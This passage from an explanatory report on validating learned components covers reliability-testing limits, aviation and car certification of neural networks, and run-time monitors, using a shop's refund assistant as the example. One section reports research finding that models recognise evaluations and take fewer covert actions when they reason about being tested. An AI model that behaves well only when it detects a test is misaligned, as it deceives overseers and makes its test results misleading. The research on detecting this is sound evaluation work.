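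Much stricter requirements soon become impractical to test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. One copy of the system would run for an average of more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

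Fixing bugs found during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six test programs and fitted a standard model of how software becomes more reliable as bugs are fixed. For one program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it survives a further time t after running for a time t₀ without a failure is:

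R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the system will run another thousand without failing. The same confidence for a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

The observer could start with more confidence, for instance because the same development method has worked before. But after n successes in n projects, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 per cent after ten. Littlewood and Strigini say that combining this kind of evidence with testing helps, but not dramatically. They also require the tests to be statistically representative of real use.

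Most agents don't need the reliability of a flight control system, and they can be easier to test. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing to show that it meets the flight target, compared with more than a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second.

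The refund assistant resembles the slower kind of system, since the shop can run many copies at once. If each run takes two minutes, a thousand copies could complete three million runs in 100 hours, enough for a bound of one in a million. A bound of one in a billion would take the same thousand copies more than 11 years, and the vendor would surely replace the model before then.

Someone also has to score all those runs. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, so doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of judging results could be trusted. They also say they did not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

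### If the model can tell that it is being tested

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make the test unrepresentative no matter how many times the team runs it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. It asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which came from real use (333).

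The researchers report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked the models to make this judgment, the scores don't show how often a model thinks about being tested during a task, or how often it acts on that thought.

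Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they recognize a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when the researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

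Agents may find fault injection especially easy to recognise as a test. Real tools seldom all fail at once, and a real order record seldom changes a kettle's price to $917. An agent that suspects a test might check every reply twice, which would make it look more robust than it is with customers. It might also take risks because it assumes no real money is involved, which would make it look less robust.

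The 3/n bound cannot correct for this, since it applies only to the test conditions. Suppose an agent recognises 2,400 of 3,000 runs as tests and is careful only in those. Only the other 600 runs represent its normal behaviour, so the bound is one in 200 instead of one in 1,000. The team can't simply discard the recognised runs, because an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A team can make it harder for the model to recognize a test by replaying real customers' messages in a test copy of the system and injecting faults that resemble ones from the team's own logs. It can also use Li and colleagues' method to measure how well the model distinguishes its test transcripts from live ones. Li and colleagues recommend publishing that score with the test results. A low score is reassuring only if the model answered honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

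## How aviation and car standards treat learned components

The aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have agreed on how to certify a small neural network that advises pilots. The network is far simpler than a language model, but the case shows what a regulator accepts when nobody can trace a component's behaviour to its requirements.

### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

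Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (who works for Collins), explains that the function's neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial at DAL D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets any objectives.

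The FAA handled it through an Issue Paper, its procedure for settling certification questions that existing guidance doesn't answer. Collins began with a white paper. The table pairs the white paper's contents with their rough counterparts in ordinary DO-178C work.

| Conventional software | Collins's network |
|---|---|
| Written requirements for what the software does | Intended use, network design and operational design domain (the conditions in which the network should work) |
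| Links from requirements to design and code | The datasets, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, tools and settings |
| Tests derived from requirements | Test results for accuracy, reliability and the criteria of the advisory function |

The second row shows the largest change. Engineers can trace a requirement to the line of code that implements it, but they can't trace "recommend an efficient altitude" to a single weight, so they use evidence about the data and the training instead.

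The approved Issue Paper records the agreed method, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements for the network. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference that the work with the FAA took over a year and was meant to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

The low assurance level made the task much easier. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes software at DAL D as a "black box". The developer tests it against its requirements, and the objectives require little examination of its internal workings and no check for unintended functions. DO-178C has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). The Collins case therefore does not show how a learned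 component could meet the other 45.

### Full coverage from a single test

Some of those extra objectives concern structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. There are three measures, and level D requires none of them. Suppose the refund assistant's harness has a rule to pay if the checking model has approved and the amount is no more than the item price.

| Measure | Level | What the tests must do | Tests for the refund rule |
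|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | C | Run every statement | One, with both conditions true |
| Decision coverage | B | Make each decision come out both true and false | Two, one that pays and one that doesn't |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | A | Show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | Three: both true, only the approval false, only the price condition false |

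Coverage helps engineers find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. If a programmer had left in a branch that pays one test account double, tests derived from the refund policy would never run it, and the coverage report would mark the branch as untested.

A neural network has few branches that could hide such behaviour. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and repeats this layer after layer, so every input goes through almost the same arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a single test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. For example, if a network has one neuron that calculates 3a − 2b, a test with a = 1 and b = 1 uses both weights. If training had produced −20 instead of −2 and this caused harmful behaviour, the same test would still give full coverage, because coverage doesn't measure whether the weights have the right values.

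Engineers can use formal methods to check a property of a small network for every input within a stated range. Cofer reports such an analysis of a collision avoidance network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Cofer argues that these techniques could support functions up to DAL A if the network has only a few numerical inputs with known limits. Networks that process images are so far too complex for these techniques.

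*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an attempt to meet level C with an image network. Of the 23 objectives it analyses, the developers met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the executable code. They justified the other five by architectural mitigation, meaning safeguards elsewhere in the system.

### The draft aviation standard

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a standard for learned components in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) defines as a group of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which engineers assess as a single entity. The usual safety assessment still applies to the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C still applies to the finished code. The new standard covers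 the data, training and model in between.

The first issue of the standard will cover only models trained offline with supervision, which means that they learn from examples with known answers and stop learning before they enter service. It will apply only up to DAL C, so developers cannot use it for functions rated level A or B in the hazard assessment.

As of early December 2026, the standard is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target publication date of 31 December and lists a committee meeting on 7 December. In August 2025, the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, are due in mid-2027.

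Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on the development process, as opposed to the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
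- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how far a small change in the input changes the output;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The FAA's concern is reasonable, since a careful process can still produce a poor model. But tests of the deployed model can cover only a sample of its possible inputs, and a flaw in how the developer collected the data may also affect the test set. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for evidence about both the development process and the deployed model's performance.

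The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) at first refused learned components at levels A and B and accepted only offline supervised learning. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge) and operations where the human is remote or absent. The announcement doesn't mention any change to the restriction on levels A and B.

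*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog article on the concept paper, reports that the paper also makes it possible to use off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. If an AI system makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could be reduced by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the public comments.

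### A wrong answer from a part that isn't broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, which come from random hardware faults or from systematic faults such as a programming mistake. A car's camera system can miss a pedestrian against a low sun even when the camera, the chip and the code all work as designed. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such hazards. It applies to functions that must interpret the car's surroundings through sensors and algorithms, such as emergency braking.

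ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, brings the two standards together for AI. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, where the system works as built but not well enough. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a model that optimises an engine's performance. The document's term for a learned component's inadequate answer is an output insufficiency. The refund assistant could fail in all three ways:

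| Cause | Example in the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Random hardware error | A flipped bit in a weight changes the refund from $48 to $38 |
| Systematic error | The harness retries after a lost confirmation and pays twice |
| Output insufficiency | The planning model reads the correct delivery date but miscounts the days |

Replacing hardware or correcting a line of code would not fix the third failure. It also differs from the outdated policy case, where the planning model works correctly but relies on a wrong document.

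The safety analysis clause in ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on such insufficiencies. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) lists the clause's methods as fault trees, FMEA, STPA, event trees, HAZOP and Bayesian networks. HAZOP is a structured review that applies guide words such as "more" or "late" to each part of a design. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events linked by conditional probabilities. Ansys, which sells tools for this work, suggests adapting the older methods by treating the AI component as a black box. An analyst would then list the component's wrong outputs without explaining them, as in the interface list for the planning model.

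The document does not specify how often a model may be wrong. ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. Each project team has to make its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO already lists the 2024 edition as due for revision.

### Remove the fault or budget for the error

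Aviation has traditionally treated a wrong answer from software as a design fault, which engineers find and remove rather than assigning the software a failure probability. One of the committee's slides on ED-324 applies this view to models: a deployed model is either "correct and qualified", perhaps with some recorded open problems, or incorrect and not qualified. But the same slide equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which implies that some wrong answers are tolerable.

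Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how both views can describe the same model. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input, so each wrong answer is systematic. The inputs it meets vary, however, and each has some probability of turning up. The model's failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

P(wrong answer) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

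The example system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor, with an allowed rate of one in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree allows four missed signs per 10,000 flights, which Pai converts to two per 10,000 signs because an average flight passes two signs. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them.

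Suppose six detections are enough and the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the system overlooks about 0.5 signs in 10,000, which is within the budget. At a 15 per cent miss rate, it overlooks about 6.7, which exceeds the budget. The threshold and miss rates are invented. Independence is doubtful, because glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. If glare hid one sign in 1,000 in all 12 images, those misses alone would be five times the budget.

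An average can also hide a concentrated risk. A network might meet its error budget across all airports but misread a particular sign every time because of its position or lighting. An airline that taxis past that sign every morning would then face a higher risk than the average.

The budget works better for wrong answers that nobody has found, since a team can't remove them one by one. Once engineers know about a misread sign, they should treat it as a fault and either retrain the network or exclude that airport from its operational design domain. Retraining changes weights that affect other answers too, so they would have to test the whole network again.

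Testing can support a budget of this size. By the 3/n rule, about 15,000 independent sign encounters without a miss would show a rate below two in 10,000. Such tests cannot show that a flight control system meets its one-in-a-billion target, so budgeting alone does not qualify learned components for levels A and B.

### The refund assistant at the entry gate

The entry conditions in aviation rules show which kinds of evidence an online shop lacks, even though the rules aren't meant for shops. The table is for a shop that rents its models from a supplier.

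| Condition | Recommended Cruise Level | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating domain | Collins declares the conditions of use | Customers can write anything, in any language |
| Frozen weights | Collins trains the network and then freezes it | The supplier can change the model |
| Traceable requirements | Evidence on data, training and tests stands in for links to code | The refund policy is written down, but the supplier holds the training data |

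The shop could narrow the operating domain by using a form with a field for the order number and a fixed list of reasons. Ordinary code could then handle many requests. The language model would get the unusual ones that don't fit the form, but those are the hardest to bound.

According to the blog article, EASA's concept paper uses the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. A developer who can't show which rule produced an output shows instead that the system was within its declared limits at the time. A program can check this for an altitude function by comparing each input with its permitted range, but no comparable check can establish that a complaint about a kettle resembles the complaints in the shop's tests.

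Frozen weights are easier to obtain. The shop can pay for a fixed model version, if the supplier offers one, or run an open-weight model on its own servers. It would also have to freeze the instructions, the harness and the serving software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, under EASA's guidance any change to the platform that runs the model requires an analysis of which assurance objectives to reassess. The shop could not do this analysis if a supplier changed its servers without notice.

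Even a frozen language model may give different outputs for the same input, unlike Collins's network as Ford describes it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents varied between runs at temperature 0. Suppliers also usually train language models partly by reinforcement learning, so the first issue of ED-324 would exclude them even when frozen.

Updating approved models is an unsolved problem in aviation too. Evans quotes Jean-Guillaume Durand of the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, who would like to update them periodically without full recertification and calls this "the next big question".

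For the third condition, the shop can write requirements such as "refund the item price, but not the delivery charge" and test the assistant against them. The shop cannot supply the evidence about training in Collins's second row, because it doesn't know what data the supplier used or how the supplier checked them. It would have to rely on tests of the deployed model, which is close to what the FAA wants.

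The two systems also differ in authority, since the cruise level function gives advice and the refund assistant makes payments. The shop could have staff approve every payment, but this may not be enough protection. EASA warns regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and Microsoft's red teamers repeatedly got past human reviewers.

### Letting a monitor carry the safety claim

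Some engineers would surround the learned component with conventional software that checks each output and takes over when necessary. They would base the safety claim on that software, to avoid certifying the learned component to a high level. Durand recommends guardrails of this kind, which detect a failing model, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network plans one manoeuvre and a backup planner plans another. A run-time monitor predicts the aircraft's path under each plan, compares both paths with the other aircraft's predicted path, and selects a plan. The scenarios included an intentionally defective network, which is a form of fault injection. The design follows the principles of the ASTM F3269-17 standard.

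In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) measured how many wrong outputs a monitor catches. They ran a pedestrian detector and a monitor in a driving simulator. The monitor enforced one rule, that the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames while a pedestrian is within 30 metres. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the detector failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent.

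Yang and Wang identified failures using the same rule that the monitor enforced, so 29 out of 31 probably overstates how well the monitor works. In the two failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. They propose an extra rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator has the data to check this rule because it contains the true identity of each object, but on the road the monitor would need another sensor to identify pedestrians.

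A monitor can therefore carry the safety claim only under certain conditions:

- Engineers can state the dangerous outputs as a precise rule.
- The monitor can observe everything the rule refers to, from a source that doesn't share the model's mistakes.
- A safe fallback exists, and there is time to use it.
- The monitor and the fallback themselves meet the assurance level that the hazard requires.

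The harness rule against refunds above the item price meets these conditions fairly well. The fallback is much easier here than in an aircraft, because the harness can withhold the refund and pass the case to staff.

Wrong rejections need a different arrangement, such as having the harness send every rejection to staff before the customer sees it. This would take some staff time but require no judgement from the monitor. It is harder to check whether the kettle arrived broken, because the customer's message may be the only evidence. A monitor can limit a fraudulent claim to $48, but it can't determine whether the shop owes the money.
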